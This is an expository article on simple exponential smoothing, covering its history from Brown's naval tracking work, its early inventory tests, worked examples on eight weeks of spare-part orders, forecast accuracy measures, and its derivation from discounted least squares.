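# Simple exponential smoothing: the recursion, its derivation from discounted least squares, and its use as a forecasting benchmark

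## Forecasting a series from its own past

Simple exponential smoothing forecasts a sequence of numbers, such as a shop's weekly sales, using only its past values. It keeps a running estimate and, each time a new figure arrives, moves that estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the figure. The updated estimate is the forecast for every later period. The method began in a wartime tracking device and became widespread through its use in stock control. Researchers now use it as a standard benchmark for new forecasting techniques, including large neural networks.

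### The parts of a series

A time series, such as monthly sales or hourly temperatures, is a set of observations of one quantity in time order, usually at equal intervals. Write y_t for the observation in period t, and T for the latest period observed. *Time series components*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, divides a series into a few parts. The level is the centre of the series, what would remain without the other parts. A trend is a predictable rise or fall in the level. A seasonal pattern repeats over a fixed cycle, as ice-cream sales do each year and supermarket sales each week. Noise is the variation that past patterns don't help to predict.

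A sudden shift in level is easy to mistake for a trend. The chapter's test is whether one can reasonably expect a similar shift in the next period. For example, winning one large customer in May shifts a supplier's level, while gaining more customers every month creates a trend.

Simple exponential smoothing estimates only the level, so forecasters usually handle seasonality separately through seasonal adjustment. If December sales are usually 20% higher than in an average month, the forecaster divides each December figure by 1.2, forecasts the adjusted series, and multiplies the forecast for next December by 1.2.

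The horizon, h, is the number of periods ahead that a forecast looks. Write ℓ_(t−1) for the estimate of the level after period t−1, which is also the forecast for period t. The one-step forecast error is then

e_t = y_t − ℓ_(t−1)

and a positive error means that the forecast was too low. Conventions differ here. *Error measures*, another chapter of the same textbook, subtracts the other way round, which reverses the sign and leaves the size alone.

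### Eight observations and the plain average

Take a series of eight values, say weekly orders for a spare part:

100, 104, 98, 102, 120, 118, 122, 119

The first four values average 101 and the last four average 119.75. The level jumped after the fourth value and has stayed up since. What should the forecast for the ninth week be?

The most familiar answer is the average of everything seen so far, and it has a justification. Suppose that the level is a constant, a, and that each observation equals a plus noise. Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the a that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

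S(a) = (y_1 − a)² + (y_2 − a)² + … + (y_T − a)²

Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling and makes large errors count heavily. The derivative of S with respect to a is −2 times the sum of the errors (y_t − a). It equals zero when y_1 + … + y_T = T·a, which gives

a = (y_1 + y_2 + … + y_T) / T

This is the plain average, ȳ. The second derivative is 2T, which is positive, so the point is a minimum. The same result follows without calculus. Deviations from the mean add up to zero, so S(a) = S(ȳ) + T(a − ȳ)², which is smallest when a = ȳ.

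The average of the eight orders is 883/8, or about 110.4, and its sum of squared errors is 732, the smallest for any constant. The constant 119.75 gives a sum of 1,435, nearly twice as large.

110.4 is a strange forecast because orders have never been near it; the closest observation is 104. OLS gave each week a weight of one eighth, so the four weeks before the jump count as much as the four weeks since. Equal weights would be right if the level were constant, but it has changed.

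### Moving averages and the naive forecast

One remedy is to drop the old data. The N-period moving average is the mean of the last N observations:

M_T = (y_T + y_(T−1) + … + y_(T−N+1)) / N

The moving average is the OLS estimate computed on only the last N observations. With N = 4 it gives 119.75 for the ninth week. With N = 1 it becomes the naive forecast, which repeats the last observation, here 119, over the whole horizon. For seasonal data, the seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, so next January's forecast is last January's figure.

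A larger N makes the forecast less sensitive to noise but slower to respond when the level changes. If the noise in each observation is independent and has variance σ², the average of N observations around a steady level has variance σ²/N. Suppose the ninth week brings 125 orders. The naive forecast rises from 119 to 125, while the four-week average rises from 119.75 to 121. But at the end of week six, two weeks into the new level, the four-week average was 109.5 because half of its data came from before the change, while the naive forecast was already 118.

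*Low-hanging fruit*, the same textbook's chapter on simple forecasts, explains when each extreme is optimal. The mean of all the data is optimal when a series varies at random around a fixed level, and the naive forecast is optimal when the series is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) notes that simple exponential smoothing lies between these extremes. It gives every past observation some weight and the most recent ones the most.

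For the ninth week, 119 and 119.75 are both defensible forecasts. They differ by less than one order, too little for the data to show which is better. A forecast of 110.4 is hard to defend, because it is about nine orders too low if the new level persists and about nine too high if the extra orders were temporary, in which case the forecaster should expect something close to 101.

### Testing on data the method has not seen

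The value 110.4 fits the history best but forecasts badly, which is an example of a general problem. SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016) quotes Hyndman, a statistician and co-author of a standard forecasting textbook: "A model that fits the data well does not necessarily forecast well." In an extreme case, a polynomial of degree seven passes exactly through all eight orders, but its forecast for week nine is minus 556.

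Forecasters therefore split a series in two. They fit the method to the earlier part, the training data, and score its forecasts on the later part, the test data. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, likewise advised against relying on the fit within the training sample. With a plain average, for example, the difference between 100 and 110.4 looks like the forecast error for week one, but nobody could have forecast 110.4 in week one because that average includes the seven weeks that followed.

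Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, describe two ways to make the split. With a fixed origin, the forecaster stops the data at one date and forecasts everything after it. With a rolling origin, the forecaster makes a forecast, reveals the next observation, and forecasts again, which yields many more errors to average. Here are one-step forecasts for the last four weeks, each made from the weeks before it:

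| Week | Orders | Mean of all earlier weeks | Mean of last four weeks | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 101 | 101 | 102 |
| 6 | 118 | 104.8 | 106 | 120 |
| 7 | 122 | 107 | 109.5 | 118 |
| 8 | 119 | 109.1 | 115.5 | 122 |
| Mean absolute error | | 14.3 | 11.8 | 6.8 |

The naive forecast has by far the lowest error overall, although no method predicted the jump in week five. In the quiet weeks two to four, the running mean has an average error of 3.1 and the naive forecast 4.7, because the naive forecast follows the noise. With so few weeks, these scores reflect the jump more than the methods' general accuracy.

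Test data can leak into training by accident. For example, Hewamalage and colleagues note that smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it lets information from the test period into the training data. Leakage is a particular worry with pretrained forecasting models, which are large networks trained on many series and then applied to new ones without further fitting. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a finding that of 401 datasets used to evaluate such models, only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. They generated their own series instead and held back the last 12 observations of each. One of their nine types of series has a jump in level, which they placed in the training data because no method can forecast a jump that falls in the test period. This let them test whether a method continues from the new level or reverts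 to the old one.

### What a benchmark is for

A forecast's error is hard to judge by itself. *Error measures* gives the example of an average error of 15 units, which is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 a month and poor for one that sells 30. Even when the scale is known, the error alone doesn't indicate whether the series was easy to forecast. Forecasters therefore compare it with the error of a benchmark, a simple method run on the same test data that a new method must beat. The benchmark should be fully specified, so that two people who apply it to the same data get the same forecasts.

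Share prices show the need for a benchmark most clearly, since tomorrow's price is usually close to today's. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026), a study of forecasts for the S&P 500 share index, criticises papers that compare neural networks only with one another. It argues that a network's error in index points does not show whether the network learned anything useful unless it is compared with the error of the naive forecast, which repeats the last price. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if a series is a true random walk, nothing can beat the naive forecast except by luck. They also warn against judging forecasts by eye, because a rolling naive forecast is the series itself shifted by one period and seems to follow the data closely on a chart.

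Forecasts used in business often fail to beat simple benchmarks. *Low-hanging fruit* cites a 2014 study by Morlidge of several businesses, in which half of the forecasts did not improve on the naive one. The benchmark must suit the data. When sales are strongly seasonal, beating the naive forecast proves little, so the seasonal naive forecast is a fairer minimum.

### Four measures of accuracy

Let ŷ_(T+h) be the forecast for h periods after T, and H the number of periods in the test data. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of |y_(T+h) − ŷ_(T+h)| over those H periods. It is in the units of the series, so nobody can sensibly average it over products that sell in tens and products that sell in thousands. Percentage errors are the usual way round this. The mean absolute percentage error is

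MAPE = (100/H) × Σ |y_(T+h) − ŷ_(T+h)| / |y_(T+h)|

MAPE is undefined if any observation is zero, and it rewards forecasts that are too low. *Error measures* demonstrates the bias with a fair die. The average roll is 3.5, and forecasting 3.5 every time gives an expected MAPE of 71%. Forecasting 2 every time gives 52%. The symmetric version divides by the average of the observation and the forecast:

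sMAPE = (200/H) × Σ |y_(T+h) − ŷ_(T+h)| / (|y_(T+h)| + |ŷ_(T+h)|)

The symmetry is only partial. When the true value is 10, a forecast of 9 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 11 scores 9.5%. When the true value is zero, every positive forecast scores 200%, whether 1 or 1,000.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, tried the existing measures on three ordinary series, among them the monthly returns on Disney shares and the sales of a lubricant. Infinite or undefined values turned up repeatedly. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error, which divides the MAE on the test data by the average error that the naive method made on the training data:

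MASE = MAE / [ (1/(T−m)) × Σ |y_t − y_(t−m)| ]

The sum runs from t = m+1 to T, where m is the length of the seasonal cycle: 12 for monthly data, 4 for quarterly data, and 1 for non-seasonal data.

As an example, we can hold back the last two weeks of orders, 122 and 119, and forecast them from the first six. The week-to-week changes in the training data are 4, 6, 4, 18 and 2 in absolute size, an average of 6.8. The mean of the six weeks, 107, misses the two test values by 15 and 12, so its MAE is 13.5 and its MASE is 13.5/6.8, or 1.99. The naive forecast, 118, misses by 4 and 1, so its MASE is 2.5/6.8, or 0.37. The jump of 18 lowers both scores by enlarging the divisor. Without it, the average change would be 4 and the naive forecast would score 0.63.

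A MASE above 1 doesn't prove that a method is bad, because the divisor measures one-step-ahead errors and the forecasts being tested may be for much longer horizons. *Error measures* cites a comparison of competitive methods in which the MASE was 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data.

The overall weighted average, OWA, combines two of these measures and sets them against a benchmark called Naive2, which is the naive forecast applied after seasonal adjustment:

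OWA = ½ × ( sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE / MASE of Naive2 )

The orders have no season, so on the two held-back weeks Naive2 is the same as the naive forecast. It has an sMAPE of 2.1% and a MASE of 0.37, while the six-week mean has an sMAPE of 11.9% and a MASE of 1.99. This gives the six-week mean an OWA of about 5.5, where a value below 1 means that a method beats Naive2. The organisers of the M4 competition, a 2018 contest on 100,000 series, ranked point forecasts by OWA, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*. Half of that score comes from sMAPE, although Hyndman and Koehler had recommended against every measure used in the previous contest, including sMAPE.

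## The recursion and the storage it saved, 1944 to 1964

The four-week moving average gave a sensible forecast of 119.75 for the ninth week, but it requires the forecaster to keep the last four figures for every product. Simple exponential smoothing (SES) keeps a single number per product and still draws on the whole history. The saving in storage made little difference to someone forecasting one series by hand, but it mattered a great deal to organisations with tens of thousands of items in stock, which were the first to adopt the method.

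### From submarines to spare parts

Robert G. Brown devised the method while working as an operations research analyst for the US Navy in the Second World War, according to Gardner's review *Exponential smoothing* (2005). In 1944 the Navy assigned him to track submarines from reports of their location. A destroyer had to fire its depth charges ahead of a moving submarine, at a lead angle that depended on the submarine's velocity. Brown's model estimated the velocity and the lead angle, and a mechanical computer called a ball-disk integrator did the calculation.

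In a ball-disk integrator, a disk turns at constant speed and a ball resting on it drives a roller. The further the ball sits from the disk's centre, the faster the roller turns, so the roller's total rotation adds up the ball's position over time. Such a device can smooth a signal if the ball's distance from the centre is proportional to the gap between the observed value, y, and the current estimate, ℓ, which the roller displays. The estimate then moves at the rate

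dℓ/dt = k(y − ℓ)

where k is a constant. If y stays still for one period, the gap shrinks by the factor e^(−k), and the estimate covers the fraction 1 − e^(−k) of the distance. With k = 0.51, for example, it covers 40% of the gap in each period.

In the early 1950s Brown adapted the idea to data that arrive once a period, and added methods for trends and seasonal patterns. One early use was forecasting demand for spare parts in the Navy's stores. According to Gardner, the method spread through the Navy's inventory systems in the 1950s because it needed less data storage than moving averages. Brown presented the work to the Operations Research Society of America in 1956 and expanded it into books in 1959 and 1963. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Exponential Smoothing* (1961), Brown and Meyer, then both at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, described the method as "a formalization of the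 familiar learning process".

Charles Holt developed the same kind of average independently of Brown in the 1950s, with funding from the Office of Naval Research. His 1957 report, *Forecasting seasonals and trends by exponentially weighted moving averages* (reprinted 2004), gave formulas for series with and without a trend and with and without a seasonal pattern. He handled trends similarly to Brown but seasonality entirely differently. In a memoir, Holt (2004) recalled that he wanted a feasible way to forecast sales product by product. The report circulated for decades without formal publication. *Charles Holt's report on exponentially weighted moving averages* (2004), which introduces the reprint, notes that it was widely cited in the meantime. Most readers learned of his ideas from a 1960 article by Peter Winters, and the version with trend and seasonality became known as the Holt-Winters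 method.

### Two forms of the same rule

Brown and Holt both wrote the rule as an average of two numbers, the new observation and the old level:

ℓ_t = α y_t + (1 − α) ℓ_(t−1)

The smoothing constant, α, lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying out the second term gives ℓ_(t−1) − α ℓ_(t−1), and collecting the two terms that contain α gives

ℓ_t = ℓ_(t−1) + α (y_t − ℓ_(t−1)) = ℓ_(t−1) + α e_t

In this error-correction form, the forecaster adds a fraction α of the latest error to the old level. The two forms produce the same forecasts, but this one needs one multiplication instead of two. It also makes it easier to see that the level rises after a forecast that was too low, falls after one that was too high, and moves further after a larger error.

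Here is the rule applied to the eight weeks of spare-part orders, with α = 0.4 and a starting level of 100:

| Week | Orders | Forecast | Error | 0.4 × error | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 104 | 100 | 4 | 1.6 | 101.6 |
| 3 | 98 | 101.6 | −3.6 | −1.44 | 100.16 |
| 4 | 102 | 100.16 | 1.84 | 0.74 | 100.90 |
| 5 | 120 | 100.90 | 19.10 | 7.64 | 108.54 |
| 6 | 118 | 108.54 | 9.46 | 3.78 | 112.32 |
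| 7 | 122 | 112.32 | 9.68 | 3.87 | 116.19 |
| 8 | 119 | 116.19 | 2.81 | 1.12 | 117.32 |

The forecast for week nine and every later week is 117.3. Over weeks five to eight, smoothing has a mean absolute error of 10.3, compared with 11.8 for the four-week average and 6.8 for the naive forecast. In the quiet weeks two to four, its average error is 3.1, lower than that of the naive forecast. Setting α to 1 would reproduce the naive forecast, and setting it to 0 would keep the level at 100.

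### The weight on each observation

The level in week eight depends on the level in week seven, which depends on the level in week six, and so on back to the start. Substituting the rule into itself once gives

ℓ_t = α y_t + α(1 − α) y_(t−1) + (1 − α)² ℓ_(t−2)

Repeating the substitution until the starting level, ℓ_0, appears gives

ℓ_t = α y_t + α(1 − α) y_(t−1) + α(1 − α)² y_(t−2) + … + α(1 − α)^(t−1) y_1 + (1 − α)^t ℓ_0

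An observation j periods old therefore has the weight α(1 − α)^j. Each weight is 1 − α times that of the next newer observation, and this geometric decline is the discrete counterpart of the exponential decay in the mechanical integrator. The observations' weights add up to 1 − (1 − α)^t and the starting level has the weight (1 − α)^t, so the total is 1.

In the example, the weights from the newest week backwards are 0.4, 0.24, 0.144, 0.086, 0.052, 0.031, 0.019 and 0.011, with 0.017 left for the starting level. The four weeks since the jump together have 87% of the weight, compared with half in the plain average.

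The starting level's weight shrinks quickly when α is 0.4 but slowly when α is small. With α = 0.1, it is still 28% after twelve months. Zehna (1966), in *Some Remarks on Exponential Smoothing*, a Naval Postgraduate School report, found that Brown had defined this weight inconsistently. Brown's 1963 textbook gave the initial observation, x_0, the weight (1 − α)^t, while his earlier papers gave it α(1 − α)^t, which amounts to starting the recursion from α x_0. Under the earlier definition the weights do not add up to 1, so if demand is exactly 100 every month and α is 0.1, the level twelve months after the initial observation is only 74.6.

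Zehna's complaint mattered in practice because the Navy's supply command had by then adopted the method widely, and many of Brown's formulas hold only after a long run of data, which a stock manager doesn't have for a newly introduced part. Later statisticians estimated the starting level and α together from the data.

### Average age and the equivalent moving average

One way to compare a given α with an N-period moving average is to match the average age of the data, counting the newest observation as zero periods old. The moving average gives equal weight to ages 0 through N − 1, so its average age is (N − 1)/2.

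For exponential smoothing after a long run of data, the average age is the sum of each age times its weight:

A = α × [ (1 − α) + 2(1 − α)² + 3(1 − α)³ + … ]

Call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by (1 − α) shifts every term along by one place, and subtracting the result from S leaves (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)³ + …, a geometric series that adds up to (1 − α)/α. The subtraction also equals αS. Since A is αS, it follows that

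A = (1 − α)/α

With α = 0.4 the average age is 1.5 periods. Setting the two average ages equal gives (1 − α)/α = (N − 1)/2, which rearranges to

α = 2/(N + 1)

An α of 0.4 therefore corresponds to a four-period average, 0.2 to nine periods, and 0.1 to nineteen. A twelve-month average corresponds to an α of about 0.15.

Astrachan and Sherbrooke (1964), in *An Empirical Test of Exponential Smoothing*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, noted that matching the variances of the smoothed level and the moving average also leads to the same formula. With independent noise of variance σ² around a steady mean, the variance of the smoothed level is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, or σ²α/(2 − α). This equals the moving average's variance, σ²/N, when α = 2/(N + 1).

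Even with equivalent settings, the two methods give different forecasts because they weight past observations differently. After a jump in the level, a four-period average closes 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the gap. Smoothing with α = 0.4 closes 40%, 64%, 78% and then 87%, and never closes it completely. In the example, the smoothed forecast was higher than the moving average in week six, at 112.3 against 109.5, and lower in week eight, at 117.3 against 119.75. Under the matching formula, about 13% of the smoothing weight always falls on observations that the moving average has dropped.

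The average age also explains why SES performs badly on a trend. If a series rises by b units every period, an average of its past values lies below its current value by b times the average age. If orders rise by 10 a week and α = 0.4, the level is 15 below the latest week's orders, and the forecast for the following week is 25 too low.

Brown corrected for the lag by smoothing the smoothed levels a second time, using the same α. The twice-smoothed series, ℓ′, lags behind ℓ by the same distance that ℓ lags behind the data. The forecaster can therefore estimate the current value as ℓ + (ℓ − ℓ′), or 2ℓ − ℓ′, and the slope as (ℓ − ℓ′) × α/(1 − α). The calculation needs two stored numbers per series.

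### Counting the storage

A forecaster can update a moving average without adding up all N values again. It is enough to add the newest value, drop the oldest and divide the difference by N:

M_t = M_(t−1) + (y_t − y_(t−N))/N

An N-period moving average requires all N past values to be kept on file, because each update drops the oldest one. For a 12-month average over 50,000 items, that is 600,000 values, whereas simple exponential smoothing stores only 50,000 levels, one for each item.

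Suppose the clerk has thrown away the old values and must guess the one due to leave the average. The natural guess is the previous average, M_(t−1). Putting it into the formula gives M_t = M_(t−1) + (y_t − M_(t−1))/N, which is exponential smoothing with α = 1/N. The data in this average have an average age of N − 1, twice that of the moving average, so it responds more slowly. Setting α = 2/(N + 1) instead makes the two ages equal.

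The saving is smaller against other methods. A plain average of the whole history also updates from very little, because the forecaster needs only the old mean and the number of periods, t:

ȳ_t = ȳ_(t−1) + (y_t − ȳ_(t−1))/t

The update for a plain average is the error-correction form of SES with 1/t in place of α. As t grows, the plain average adjusts by a smaller fraction of each new error, while SES always adjusts by the fraction α.

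Storing 600,000 numbers instead of 50,000 was expensive on the business machines of the 1950s. Many firms kept their stock records on punched cards, which they sorted and tabulated on electromechanical equipment. A standard card had 80 columns of one character each. Twelve monthly figures of five digits fill 60 columns, which leaves 20 for the part number, the price, the stock on hand and other data. Storing a single five-digit level instead leaves 75. Early computers helped more with arithmetic than with storage. Winters ran his calculations on an IBM 650, whose magnetic drum held at most a few thousand ten-digit numbers, so an inventory program had to read most items' records from cards or tape and write them back at every update.

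IBM's *IMPACT* (1962), a manual for its inventory software, put the stock of a typical wholesaler at 10,000 to more than 100,000 items. Each needed a new forecast every month or half-month to set the order point, the stock level at which the buyer should reorder. In the manual's example of a wholesaler with 10,988 items, the 13 best-selling items brought in $1.6 million, as much as the bottom 4,400 combined. A firm could afford to have an analyst study the 13, but for the 4,400 it needed a rule that cost almost nothing per item. The manual's forecasting chapter introduced exponential smoothing as "a newer scheme". *Some Observations on Adaptive Forecasting*, an article in *Management Science*, recommended it as an "easy, quick and cheap method".

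The storage saving now matters mainly for very large collections of series and for small sensors with little memory. At four bytes each, 600,000 numbers occupy 2.4 megabytes, less than many photographs taken on a phone. A retailer with 100,000 products in 1,000 shops, however, has 100 million series. A year of daily sales for all of them takes about 146 gigabytes, while one level for each takes 0.4 gigabytes. Even then, a forecaster who wants to estimate α from past errors needs the past data, so the saving is complete only if α is fixed in advance.

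Simple exponential smoothing remained in use after the early computers whose storage it saved were gone. Laryea, Coleman and Grimes (2018), in *Forecasting Critical Aircraft Launch & Recovery Equipment (ALRE) Components Demand*, reported that the Navy's supply command still used it to forecast demand for the parts of aircraft-carrier launch and landing gear. The three naval officers compared it with three alternatives, and it came second to the Holt-Winters method. They tested only the tenth of the parts that accounted for the most spending, because forecasting all of them would have taken the analysts too long. They also warned that demand for these parts was so low that any forecast was very unreliable.

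### Winters's test on three sales series

Winters (1960), in *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages*, published the first widely read test. Winters argued that rules for reordering and production need frequent forecasts for thousands of individual products, so a method must be quick, cheap to store and easy to update. For products with stable sales and little seasonality, he considered the simple version satisfactory. His test, however, used the fuller version, which keeps a level ℓ, a trend b and a set of seasonal factors F. With m periods in the seasonal cycle and three weights A, B and C, each between 0 and 1, the updates are:

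ℓ_t = A (y_t / F_(t−m)) + (1 − A)(ℓ_(t−1) + b_(t−1))

F_t = B (y_t / ℓ_t) + (1 − B) F_(t−m)

b_t = C (ℓ_t − ℓ_(t−1)) + (1 − C) b_(t−1)

Each line is an exponential average of a new estimate and an old one, and the first line adjusts for seasonality using last year's factor. The forecast h periods ahead is (ℓ_t + h·b_t) × F_(t−m+h), for h up to one full cycle. For monthly data the method stores 14 numbers per product: the level, the trend and twelve seasonal factors.

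The three series were monthly sales of a cooking utensil over seven years, two-monthly sales of one can size of one colour of paint over five years, and the number of cellars dug each month for prefabricated houses in one area over seven years. Winters used the first three years of the utensil and cellar data, and the first two of the paint data, to set the starting values. He then made one-step forecasts of the remaining periods with a rolling origin. To find good weights, he tried 216 combinations on the utensil series, then searched more finely around the best values for all three.

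He set the results against two conventional rules. One averaged the last two periods. The other, a seasonal moving average, multiplied the average of the last full year by a seasonal factor. The table gives the standard deviation of the one-step errors:

| Method | Utensil | Paint | Cellars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of last two periods | 733 | 177.9 | 28.6 |
| Seasonal moving average | 512 | 97.5 | 22.6 |
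| Smoothing, best weights for each series | 479 | 83.5 | 19.0 |
| Smoothing, A = 0.2, B = 0.4, C = 0.1 for all | 494 | 85.5 | 22.2 |

With the best weights for each series, smoothing had 6%, 14% and 16% less error than the seasonal moving average. This overstates the advantage, because Winters chose the weights on the same periods he used for scoring, while the moving average had no weights to tune. The common set of weights is a fairer comparison, with 4%, 12% and 2% less error, although he picked that set after seeing the scores too. He also found that the error changed fairly little near the best weights, so a firm could use one set for a large class of products instead of searching separately for each.

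Much of the gain on the utensil series came from revising the seasonal factors and the trend. When Winters kept both at their starting values by setting B and C to zero, the lowest error on his first grid was 607, higher than the seasonal moving average's error. The best weights for the cellar series, by contrast, were A = 0.4 with B and C at zero, presumably because its seasonal pattern hardly changed. Even the best forecasts were rough. Winters estimated that about 65% of them would fall within 31% of actual sales for the utensil, 38% for the paint and 26% for the cellars.

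The seasonal moving average stores 24 numbers for each product with monthly data (twelve past sales figures and twelve seasonal factors), while exponential smoothing stores 14. Smoothing took slightly longer to compute. Three series from three firms are too few to show that one method is generally more accurate, and none of the runs used simple exponential smoothing alone.

### RAND's test on aircraft parts

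Astrachan and Sherbrooke tested the simple version on many more items to find out whether it would make the Air Force's forecasts of demand for spare parts more accurate. The Air Force was then using unweighted averages, and the Navy had already changed to smoothing.

Its first experiment covered 125 parts of the B-52 bomber, with 33 months of demand from two bases, and 23 components of the Falcon missile, with 26 months. The two analysts compared ten techniques. Eight were versions of smoothing, with α at 0.1 or 0.2, with or without Brown's trend, and applied either to raw demand or to demand per unit of activity. Activity meant flying hours for the bomber and test checkouts for the missile. The other two were the cumulative rate, which is all demand so far divided by all activity so far, and a nine-month moving average, which they chose to match an α of 0.2. From each month in the test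 they forecast the next twelve and measured the average monthly error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. This suited the Air Force, which needed to know total demand over a long delivery time.

For each part they recorded which technique most often had the smallest error, and no technique stood out. On the bomber parts, the cumulative rate did better than smoothing of demand per flying hour with α = 0.1 on 59 parts and worse on 62. Trend versions did best on the 53 parts with no demand in the first year, as expected for parts whose demand was only beginning. On the missile, information about activity mattered far more than the choice of average. Accounting for checkouts substantially improved the forecasts for 19 of the 23 components, because the Air Force was bringing the missile into service quickly during those months.

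Counting wins treats a narrow win and a wide one alike, and a one-cent part the same as an expensive one. For their second experiment Astrachan and Sherbrooke therefore measured the cost of a bad forecast in dollars. They used the standard formula for order size, which balances the cost of placing orders against the cost of holding stock. A wrong forecast leads to the wrong order size and so to extra cost. If r is the forecast divided by actual demand, the extra cost is proportional to

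√r + 1/√r − 2

and to the square root of the item's unit cost times its demand. The expression is zero when the forecast is right, and it is the same for a forecast of half the true demand as for one of double.

The data were ten quarters of issues from an Air Force depot, covering 425 low-cost B-52 items. The analysts forecast the next three quarters from the average rate over the base period, or from smoothing with α at 0.2 or 0.3. The average extra cost per item was:

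| Technique | History: quarters 1–4; test: 5–7 | History: quarters 4–7; test: 8–10 | History: quarters 1–7; test: 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | $9.22 | $4.96 | $4.88 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | $9.18 | $4.86 | $4.58 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | $9.05 | $4.79 | $4.46 |

Smoothing cost less in every column, and a smoothing constant of 0.3 cost less than 0.2. The largest difference was about 9%. Three statistical tests found no significant difference between the techniques, either on all 425 items or on the 292 with at least ten issues in the first seven quarters. In the last two columns, which cover the same test period, three more quarters of history reduced the cost by at most 7%. Astrachan and Sherbrooke suspected that demand data more than about two years old had almost no value for forecasting.

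Two features of the design made a large difference between the techniques unlikely. First, the smoothing runs started from the average over the base period, which was also the forecast they were compared with. With α = 0.2, this starting value keeps 41% of the weight after four quarters of history, so the forecasts were bound to be close. After seven quarters it keeps 21%, and the gap between the techniques was wider. Second, the cost measure is not very sensitive to forecast error, since a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two raises the combined cost of ordering and holding by only 6%. The measure also leaves out the cost of running out of stock, which the two analysts considered extremely important but could not price.

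Demand was also very erratic. One $4.50 part had ten issues in the seventh quarter and none in the other nine quarters. If orders arrived at random, the variance of demand would be about equal to its mean, but at this depot it was often 50 or 100 times the mean. Bases ordered large quantities at long intervals, which exaggerated the swings in the depot's figures. The method that worked best for a part with four quarters of history was often not the best with seven, so a manager would have gained little by choosing a method for each part.

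Astrachan and Sherbrooke concluded that smoothing was no more accurate than the existing procedure but had computational advantages. Smoothing needed one stored average per item, and a user could change its speed of response by changing α. The storage advantage was large only compared with a moving average, because the cumulative rate needed only two running totals per part, demand and activity.

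## Deriving the recursion from discounted least squares, 1959 to 1963

Brown and Holt recommended smoothing for its low cost and its sensible weights, which shrink as the data get older. Neither reason explains why the weights should shrink geometrically, or how to start the calculation when there is no previous level to adjust. According to Zehna, the name "exponential smoothing" seems to date from a 1959 article by Brown. Over the next four years, Brown and several others connected the method to least squares by showing that the smoothed level is, in the long run, the least-squares estimate of a constant when older errors count for less.

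### The criterion and its solution

Ordinary least squares gave the plain average of the eight orders, 110.4, because it looked for the constant a with the smallest sum of squared errors. Discounted least squares (DLS) makes one change. It multiplies the squared error of an observation j periods old by β^j, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1:

S(a) = (y_T − a)² + β(y_(T−1) − a)² + β²(y_(T−2) − a)² + … + β^(T−1)(y_1 − a)²

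With β = 0.6, the error for week eight counts in full, the error for week seven at 60%, and the error for week one at 0.6^7, or 2.8%. Discounting makes sense if the level may have changed since the older observations, as it did in week five.

The derivative of S with respect to a is −2 times the sum of the terms β^j (y_(T−j) − a). Setting it to zero puts the discounted sum of the observations on one side and a times the sum of the weights on the other. Call the two sums N_T and D_T:

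N_T = y_T + β y_(T−1) + β² y_(T−2) + … + β^(T−1) y_1

D_T = 1 + β + β² + … + β^(T−1)

The solution is their ratio:

ℓ_T = N_T / D_T

The second derivative is 2D_T, which is positive, so the ratio minimizes S(a). As with the plain average, completing the square gives the same answer without calculus, since S(a) = S(ℓ_T) + D_T (a − ℓ_T)². D_T replaces T, the number of observations in the undiscounted version, and can be read as an effective sample size. For the eight orders with β = 0.6, D_8 is 2.458, so eight weeks of data count as about two and a half. N_8 is 289.09, and the forecast for week nine is 117.61.

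### Updating with two stored numbers

Nobody needs to add up the whole history each week. When a new observation arrives, every older one ages by a period, which multiplies its weight by β, and the new one enters with a weight of 1. Therefore

N_T = y_T + β N_(T−1)

D_T = 1 + β D_(T−1)

and both sums start from zero. To turn these into a rule for the level, replace N_(T−1) with D_(T−1) ℓ_(T−1), and then β D_(T−1) with D_T − 1. This gives N_T = y_T + (D_T − 1) ℓ_(T−1), and dividing by D_T gives

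ℓ_T = ℓ_(T−1) + (y_T − ℓ_(T−1)) / D_T

This is the error-correction form of smoothing with 1/D_T in place of α. Engineers call the fraction of the error that goes into the level the gain. D_T is a geometric series that adds up to (1 − β^T)/(1 − β), so the gain is

1/D_T = (1 − β) / (1 − β^T)

It equals 1 in the first period and falls towards 1 − β as β^T shrinks to nothing. In that steady state the rule is simple exponential smoothing with α = 1 − β. Here are both versions on the orders, with the constant-gain recursion starting from 100 as before:

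| Week | Orders | D_T | Exact gain | Exact DLS level | Level with constant gain 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 104 | 1.600 | 0.625 | 102.50 | 101.60 |
| 3 | 98 | 1.960 | 0.510 | 100.20 | 100.16 |
| 4 | 102 | 2.176 | 0.460 | 101.03 | 100.90 |
| 5 | 120 | 2.306 | 0.434 | 109.26 | 108.54 |
| 6 | 118 | 2.383 | 0.420 | 112.93 | 112.32 |
| 7 | 122 | 2.430 | 0.412 | 116.66 | 116.19 |
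| 8 | 119 | 2.458 | 0.407 | 117.61 | 117.32 |

The exact version needs no starting value, because a gain of 1 in the first period makes the estimate independent of any earlier level. It requires storing a second number, D_T, but this depends only on how many periods have passed, so all products introduced in the same period can share it.

The difference of 0.30 in week eight comes entirely from the starting value. Unrolling the constant-gain recursion shows that its level is (1 − β^T) times the exact DLS level plus β^T times ℓ_0. In week eight the weight on the starting value is 0.6^8, or 0.0168, and the exact level is 17.61 above the starting value of 100, so the difference is 0.0168 × 17.61, or 0.30.

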